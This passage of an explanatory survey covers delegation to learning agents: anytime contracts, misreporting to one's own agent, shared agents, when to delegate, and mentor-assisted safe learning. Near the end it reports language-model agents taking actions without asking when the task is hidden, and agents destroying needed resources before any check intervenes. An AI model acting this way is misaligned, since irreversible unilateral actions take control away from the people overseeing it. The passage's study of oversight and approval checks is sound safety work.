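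A subscription has no fixed end at which to inspect the work. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) finds that in such cases the best contracts are closely related to statistical tests that stay valid whenever the customer stops. The basic ingredient is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if the provider did what it promised, divided by their probability if it did not. Suppose the promised model answers 90% of questions correctly and a cheap substitute 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.25. A payment tied to this ratio rewards the provider for results that the substitute would be unlikely to produce.

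Language models can also act as the principal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models offered contracts to other language models. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to trust-based ones, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to what game theory predicts.

### Misleading one's own agent

A principal can have reason to lie even to a perfectly obedient learner. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) considers users who each tell a learning program their costs or preferences and then let the programs compete.

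Suppose two depots serve the same town, and each has a program that decides how many thousand parcels a day to carry. If they carry $Q$ thousand in total, the price per parcel is $14 - Q$ pounds. Each parcel costs either depot £4. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. When no-regret learners play this game, their average behaviour approaches its Nash equilibrium, a pair of volumes from which neither side could gain by moving alone. But the programs know only the costs that the managers reported. If those are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first program settles on

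$$q_1 = \frac{14 + x_2 - 2x_1}{3}$$

and the second on the same formula with the reports exchanged. The table shows daily profits in thousands of pounds, calculated with the true cost of £4.

| Reported costs | Volumes (thousands) | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 and £4 | 3.33 and 3.33 | £7.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| £1.50 and £4 | 5 and 2.5 | £6.50 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| £2 and £2 | 4 and 4 | £6 | 8 and 8 |

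A manager who reports £1.50 makes the program carry more parcels than is profitable at the current price. The other program responds to the lower price by cutting its own volume, and the first depot gains more from that cut than it loses on the excess parcels. The depot whose manager reported honestly loses almost half its profit. When both managers choose their reports this way, they end up at £2 each. Neither can then gain by changing only their own report, but both are worse off than if they had told the truth, and their customers pay less.

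Like the service bonus that helped a short-sighted program book repairs, the false cost departs from what the principal values. But here the program has no limitation to correct, since it responds well to whatever the other program does. The program ignores how its own behaviour affects the other program's, and the manager profits from that effect.

Economists found the same effect among human managers in the 1980s and called it strategic delegation. John Vickers, and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, showed that owners in this kind of market gain by paying managers partly for sales instead of only for profit. A manager whose pay depends half on profit and half on sales revenue counts only half of each parcel's cost, and so behaves like a program given a cost of £2 per parcel. In the classic argument, the rival has to know about the manager's contract to react to it, but a learning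 program doesn't need this information because it reacts to the price.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honest reports are stable in this market only if one firm would carry nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs and so can't report less. In some other games, where one user has an option that is best whatever the other does, misreporting can leave both users better off. In matching pennies, one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In an uneven version of this game, where some outcomes have larger stakes than others, either user can gain by misreporting while the other is honest. But once both have settled on reports that neither wants to change, they earn exactly what they would have earned by both reporting honestly.

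### When is an honest report best?

In an auction, whether it is best to state an item's true value can depend on whether a person bids directly or through a learning program. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly can't do better than bid the true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so it is better to bid less than the true value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, find the reverse when learning programs bid for their users. Users gain by misreporting their values to their programs in second-price auctions, while in first-price auctions it is best to report truthfully, whatever the other users do.

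Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, explains such cases with a single quantity. Let $m^*$ be the action the program takes after an honest report, and let the reachable actions be all those that some report would produce. Then

$$\text{gain from the best false report} = \max_{m\ \text{reachable}} U(m) - U(m^*)$$

where $U$ is the user's true expected utility. Suppose a simple program bids whatever value its user reports. The item is worth £10 to the user, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10. In a first-price auction an honest report always wins and always pays £10, so the user gains nothing. A report of £5 wins half the time with a profit of £5, for an average of £2.50. In a second-price auction an honest report is best. This is the opposite of the result for learning programs, because a no-regret learner works out for itself how far below the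 reported value to bid.

Dube concludes that honesty is best exactly when the program is loyal, meaning that an honest report already leads to the best action the program can reach. This is true by definition, but the word "loyal" may mislead. In the Cournot market, both programs are loyal in the everyday sense, and an honest report would be best if the rival's volume stayed fixed at 3.33. The formula gives the right answer for that market only if $U(m)$ covers all the consequences of an action, including how the rival's program adjusts.

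### Choosing how fast an agent learns

A principal who reports the truth can still influence a rival through the program's other settings. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) let two firms choose only how fast their pricing programs learn. In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge a high price and loses 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each firm does better with the low price whichever price the other charges, so both programs move steadily towards it and eventually reach it at any learning speed.

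A firm can earn more from a program that learns at a moderate speed than from the fastest possible one. Cutting the price is worth 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price rival, so a program that cuts its price quickly increases the other program's gain from doing the same. If both start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, the rival's speed is 1, and future profits count for less, the first firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for a range of such markets, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium, which prolongs the period of high prices. If cutting the price is worth more against a high-price rival, the effect is reversed and each firm always prefers to learn faster.

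The paper concludes that regulators cannot rule out long periods of high prices just by knowing where pricing programs will end up. The firms in this example gain at their customers' expense, whereas the depots that reported false costs drove prices down.

### One agent with two principals

Principals with different interests may also agree to share an agent. A natural goal for the agent is to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, with weights the principals negotiate. John Harsanyi showed that, when the principals have the same beliefs, any Pareto optimal policy maximises such a sum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another.

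*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that this fails when beliefs differ. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

With equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, because $20 + 20$ is more than 30. The colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake, so it doesn't affect the sum. Alice and Bob each expect 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob now each expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this plan, but no fixed weights would lead the robot to choose it. A weight above 2/3 for Alice gives her the cake whatever its colour,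 a weight below 1/3 gives it to Bob, and any weight in between divides it.

Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2]$$

$o$ is everything the agent has observed, and $P_j(o)$ is the probability of those observations under principal $j$'s beliefs, given the agent's actions. $E_j[U_j]$ is the utility that principal $j$ would now expect from the action. The agent judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better. In the cake example, a red tint changes the equal weights to $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ for Alice and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for Bob, a ratio of nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. If both had made the same predictions, the ratio would never change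 and Harsanyi's fixed sum would be correct.

An experiment tested this with a simulated robot on a frozen lake with two goals. One principal wanted the robot to reach the first goal and believed that its moves never failed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would slip. The robot set off for the second goal. After eight moves without a slip, the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's ($1/0.8^8 \approx 6$), and the robot turned towards the first goal. On a lake where moves could slip, the robot slipped on its first move. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight dropped permanently to zero.

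Desai and colleagues describe the arrangement as a way of settling a bet. As with other bets, the loser may want to leave the agreement. In the first run on the lake, the second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the robot changed direction.

Perhaps a shared agent also shouldn't always exploit such disagreements. The theorem describes how to serve principals who still disagree, but it doesn't show that their disagreement is worth preserving. Alice and Bob each expect 27, a total of 54, from a plan that always gives a whole cake to one person. That plan actually produces a total of 30, while dividing the cake produces 40. At least one of them is badly wrong about the camera. If they tested it together before programming the robot and came to agree on the odds, they would no longer both prefer that plan and could divide the cake.

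The theorem also assumes that each principal's beliefs are known, and Alice has a reason to misreport hers. If she claims to think that red and green are equally likely, a red tint still gives her enough weight to get the whole cake. After a green tint, Bob's share of the weight is $0.45/0.70$, or about 64%, just under the two-thirds he needs, so the robot divides the cake. Alice now expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$ under her true beliefs. Bob expects $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, which is less than he would get if the robot ignored the colour and cut the cake in half.

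## Which decisions should be delegated, and when should the agent ask?

A principal can also keep a decision instead of delegating it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when delegating is better for a principal who is unsure of the agent's beliefs and values. The answer depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), alignment (how well its values match the principal's) and reach (the range of options it can find and carry out). Reach also affects the decisions the agent will face.

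### A better-informed agent with different values

In one example, Alice can open a sealed box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and she has to pay if the amount is negative. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets nothing.

Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one amount for Alice's box. But he values money by the square root of the amount, so 225 is worth 15 to him and −400 is worth −20. He opens Alice's box if the values of the remaining amounts add up to more than zero.

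| Amount ruled out | Sum of Bob's values for the rest | Bob's choice | Alice's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 | Open | 116.67 |
| 25 | −20 + 10 + 15 = 5 | Open | −25 |
| 100 | −20 + 5 + 15 = 0 | Leave shut | 0 |
| 225 | −20 + 5 + 10 = −5 | Leave shut | 0 |

Each row is equally likely, so Alice averages 22.92 by delegating. If Bob had shared her values, he would have left the box shut in the second case too, and she would have averaged 29.17. His different values therefore lower her average by 6.25, much less than his information is worth.

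Alice should accept any fee below 22.92. Herrmann and colleagues set Bob's fee at 50 and still recommend delegation because of a scoring error, although Alice would lose about 27 each time. Bob's values change the decision only in the second row, where they make him too bold, because the square root shrinks a loss of 400 more than it shrinks the gains. The paper is therefore wrong to credit his caution with protecting Alice from the large loss.

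Reach can matter even when accuracy and alignment are perfect. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, worth 2, 0 and a negative amount on average. She leaves the last one shut and averages 0.67 across the three. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9 across all five. If the worst option within an agent's reach were better than Alice's best, she would gain by delegating even to an agent that was trying to harm her. Greater reach can also harm her, because an agent that can negotiate large deals by itself can make mistakes that she never could.

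(Expected payoff is the safest way to compare such cases. The score that Herrmann and colleagues use when the two parties face different problems counts a missed gain as a loss as well as leaving it out of the gains, so it can favour acting alone when delegation would earn more.)

### Delegating every decision

Alice's gain from delegating is an average over one kind of decision. A principal willing to delegate every possible decision needs far more from the agent. If the two share the same values, the requirement is total trust, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she expects at least that amount too. Herrmann and colleagues take this condition from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues.

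If the principal's and agent's values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition. The agent must prefer one option to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and values.

A variation on one of their examples shows why. A bet on tomorrow's weather pays 1 if it rains, and the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent knows whether it will rain, but dislikes betting and turns down any bet that would gain less than 0.2. If the bet costs 0.4, the principal would take it and gain 0.1 on average. The agent would take it only when rain is coming, and would gain 0.3 on average, counting the dry days when it doesn't bet. If the bet costs 0.9, neither would take it. At every price, delegating is at least as good for the principal as deciding alone.

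Now a bookmaker offers a bet at 0.9 that is void unless the agent has forecast rain. Because the forecast is always right, the principal would take the bet and gain 0.05 on average. The agent would turn it down because a gain of 0.1 is too small. So the principal should keep this decision, even though the agent knows more and the two nearly agree.

The proof works the same way. Wherever the agent's preferences differ from an informed principal's, the proof constructs a choice that matters only in that case, so the agent's better information in other cases cannot make up for the mistake. This requires a very wide range of possible decisions. A manager who delegates only the choice between two routes will never face a bet like the bookmaker's. But an agent that accepts requests from strangers might, since somebody who knows its quirks can design requests to exploit them.

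### Learning by trial whom to trust

The principal may not know enough about the agent to calculate any of this in advance. Herrmann and colleagues therefore describe a delegation bandit, in which the two arms are acting alone and delegating. The principal records the average payoff of each arm, adds a bonus to each average, and chooses the arm with the higher total. An arm's bonus shrinks as she tries it more often, so she doesn't neglect an arm because of a few bad results. In their simulations, this rule reliably found the better arm when payoffs varied little.

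Rare disasters make payoffs vary a great deal. Suppose hiring a courier firm saves the depot £10 on an ordinary day, but one day in 1,000 the firm makes a mistake that costs £20,000. Delegation loses about £10 a day on average, yet a manager who tried it for 500 days would have a 61% chance of seeing only savings. To estimate the risk properly, the depot would have to pay for several of these mistakes, and the first might put it out of business.

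Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Practising on small decisions limits the harm from mistakes, but it helps only if the agent behaves the same way on large ones.

### Mistakes that cannot be repaired

An agent that is still learning its job has the same difficulty. If it had all the probabilities, it could easily work out when to ask for help. Suppose a question costs £2 of the manager's time and a wrecked van costs £20,000. If the manager knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of wrecking the van is more than one in 10,000. But an agent that has never crossed a certain bridge has no records from which to estimate such a small chance.

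Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if regret must keep growing in proportion to time once the agent has entered it. In the simplest example, one action earns 1 per step as long as the agent keeps taking it, and another leads to a state that earns 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no learning rule can do well both in this problem and in the version with the actions swapped. Avoiding unknown actions doesn't solve this, since an unknown action might be the only way to a high reward.

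Most regret guarantees don't account for traps. Some assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, and others return it to the start after each attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a third approach compares the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, a program whose van has sunk in a river incurs no further regret, because no policy could deliver anything from there.

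The depot's ε-greedy program would be dangerous here. With ε at 0.1 and two routes, it takes the less favoured route on 5% of trips. If a bridge on that route will collapse under the van, the program has a 99.4% chance of taking that route within 100 trips. Kosoy notes that learners designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Handing uncertain steps to an advisor

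In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can choose an action or let an advisor choose it. The advisor's action has the same effect as the agent's own would have had, and the agent sees what the advisor did. Kosoy makes these assumptions:

- The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. The numbers of states and actions are also finite.
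- The advisor never takes an action that destroys value in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor takes one of the best long-run actions with at least some minimum probability.

The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each period, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action here. If so, it lets the advisor choose. Otherwise it acts.
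3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

The check works because the advisor takes only safe actions, so anything the advisor does must be safe. Suppose the depot has three routes, one of which has the weak bridge. The driver knows which one and tosses a coin each day to choose between the other two, which deliver 60% and 40% of parcels. If the driver takes route X on the first day, the program learns that X is safe. After two more days of delegation, on average, it sees the driver take the other safe route too. The program can then compare the two without ever trying the bridge. The driver delivers 50% of parcels on average, while the program ends up delivering close to 60%.

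Kosoy's bounds depend on the horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. The average loss per step, compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to $H^{-1/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegated steps is at most proportional to $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average loss falls by a factor of 10, and the bound on delegated steps rises by a factor of 10, so the bound on their share of the horizon falls by a factor of 1,000. The agent can still enter a trap if it has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis, but this becomes less likely as the horizon grows and the agent adjusts its settings accordingly.

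The main obstacle in practice is the number of hypotheses, $N$, because both bounds grow roughly as $N^{3/2}$. If a town has 20 bridges and each may be sound or weak, there are about a million hypotheses, which contribute a factor of about a billion to the bounds. The requirement that the advisor never enters a trap is also demanding, because a driver who didn't know about the weak bridge would sooner or later take the van across it.

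### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply one answer to many similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff at each step is the chance of getting through it without irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 37%. The total risk therefore has to fall towards zero, but ordinary regret guarantees cover only the average per step.

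Their first result is that, in general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero, the agent is almost certain in the worst case to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. This is because situations can fall into more unrelated groups than the agent can ask about, so it must guess in most of them.

Safety becomes possible under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalisation:

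$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ is a constant. If $x'$ is close to $x$, doing in $x$ what the mentor would do in $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$.

The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to keep its predictions accurate. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The predictions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

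The 2025 paper extends this to tasks in which the agent must also earn reward and each action affects what is possible later. Its measure of regret runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap pays for it on every later step. Over $T$ steps, both the total regret and the number of questions grow at most about as fast as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore falls to zero, but very slowly. Leaving out constants, the bound gives these figures:

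| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

These limits apply to the worst case, and an agent may need far fewer questions in practice. The agent has to ask so many partly because it learns only from the mentor's answers, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would help considerably. The agent also has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

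Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, but this agent aims only to match its mentor. It never uses the rewards it earns, so if its mentor always took the 40% route, it would learn to take that route too.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, need neither a finite list of hypotheses nor a measure of similarity. Their agent can consider an infinite list of models of the world, including every model that a computer could simulate. The robot that avoided lava planned for the worst plausible reward, and this agent plans for the worst plausible world:

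1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, $\beta$.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected return under the worst of these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case return, by a randomly chosen margin, the mentor takes the next step. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case return of zero.

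An agent that is 97% sure a bridge will hold crosses it when $\beta = 0.95$, because it leaves out the model in which the bridge collapses. When $\beta = 0.99$, the agent includes that model and stays off the bridge.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, as long as a computer can detect it within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

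$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent gives the true model at the start. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops forever. The number $c_E$ is the initial probability of this model divided by $w$. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models fit the evidence equally well, so experience can't make the second any less plausible compared with the first. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in consideration and gives any plan that causes $E$ a worst-case return of zero.

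Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it in advance. But $\beta$ may have to be extremely high. If $w$ is 1% and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, limiting the probability to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.99999%.

The same reasoning applies to welcome events, so the mentor has to be the first to try anything new. The agent can still improve on the mentor by repeating what works. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the first. However, nobody can compute this agent's choices except in very simple cases, and the theorems give no upper limit on how long it will need the mentor.

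| | Long-run performance | What the agent needs from its mentor | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Close to the best possible | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | About $H^{1/4}$ steps |
| Plaut and colleagues | Close to the mentor's | Follows a policy from a known, learnable family | About $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least the mentor's | Follows a policy the agent considers possible, and does not cause the harm first | Falls to zero at an unknown rate |

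### Do language models know when to ask?

None of these methods can be applied directly to a large language model, which has no explicit list of possible worlds and no reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Pessimism comes closest to current practice, because the KL penalty described earlier already penalizes a model for departing from a base model that imitates people. If those people would never take some action, a perfect imitator would give it a probability of zero, and the KL penalty for taking it would be infinite. But an imitator that is unsure might give the action a probability of one in 1,000. The penalty for always taking it is then only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

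*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator of a trusted person as the base model. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of that person, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the imitator takes the first action 70% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%. With enough pessimism, the penalty for departing from this base model is at least as strong as it would be with the trusted person's exact policy. The paper notes that the continuing need for human help may be a serious drawback.

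The mentors in these theorems act themselves, whereas users of AI agents more often approve or reject actions that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that approving proposals is riskier, because a person might never stumble into a complicated sequence of steps that ends in disaster, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes the first step.

An agent may also need different kinds of help. For example, a delivery program that has its manager's permission to use the motorway may still need to ask which customer the parcel is for. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether language models can choose correctly between acting, asking for permission, requesting missing information and refusing.

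Evidence suggests that models often act when they should ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's and gave models the option of asking what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, still took an ordinary action in 81% of responses in a household simulation, 37% in a science simulation and 95% in a shopping simulation. The models could still see their earlier actions, which may sometimes have made the task clear, but that seems unlikely to explain such high figures.

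Better estimates of uncertainty might not be enough to correct this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models moving around simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. An agent could therefore represent a situation as unfamiliar and go ahead anyway, so a separate check that can stop the action may be safer than relying on the agent to ask.

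The check also has to come early enough to prevent irreversible mistakes. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a system in which a fast model makes most decisions and a larger one takes over for two steps when the fast model starts repeating itself. This helps an agent that is stuck, but in a cooking task the fast model can destroy a necessary ingredient before any repetition appears. The paper suggests adding checks before irreversible actions.

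A principal could list such actions and require approval for each, however confident the agent is. At the depot, the manager could let the program choose freely among routes that a van has already driven, but decide personally when to send a van down a new one. This rule requires no estimate of probability, and the manager makes only one decision per route. It would not help if a bridge on a familiar route had become weak since the last trip.
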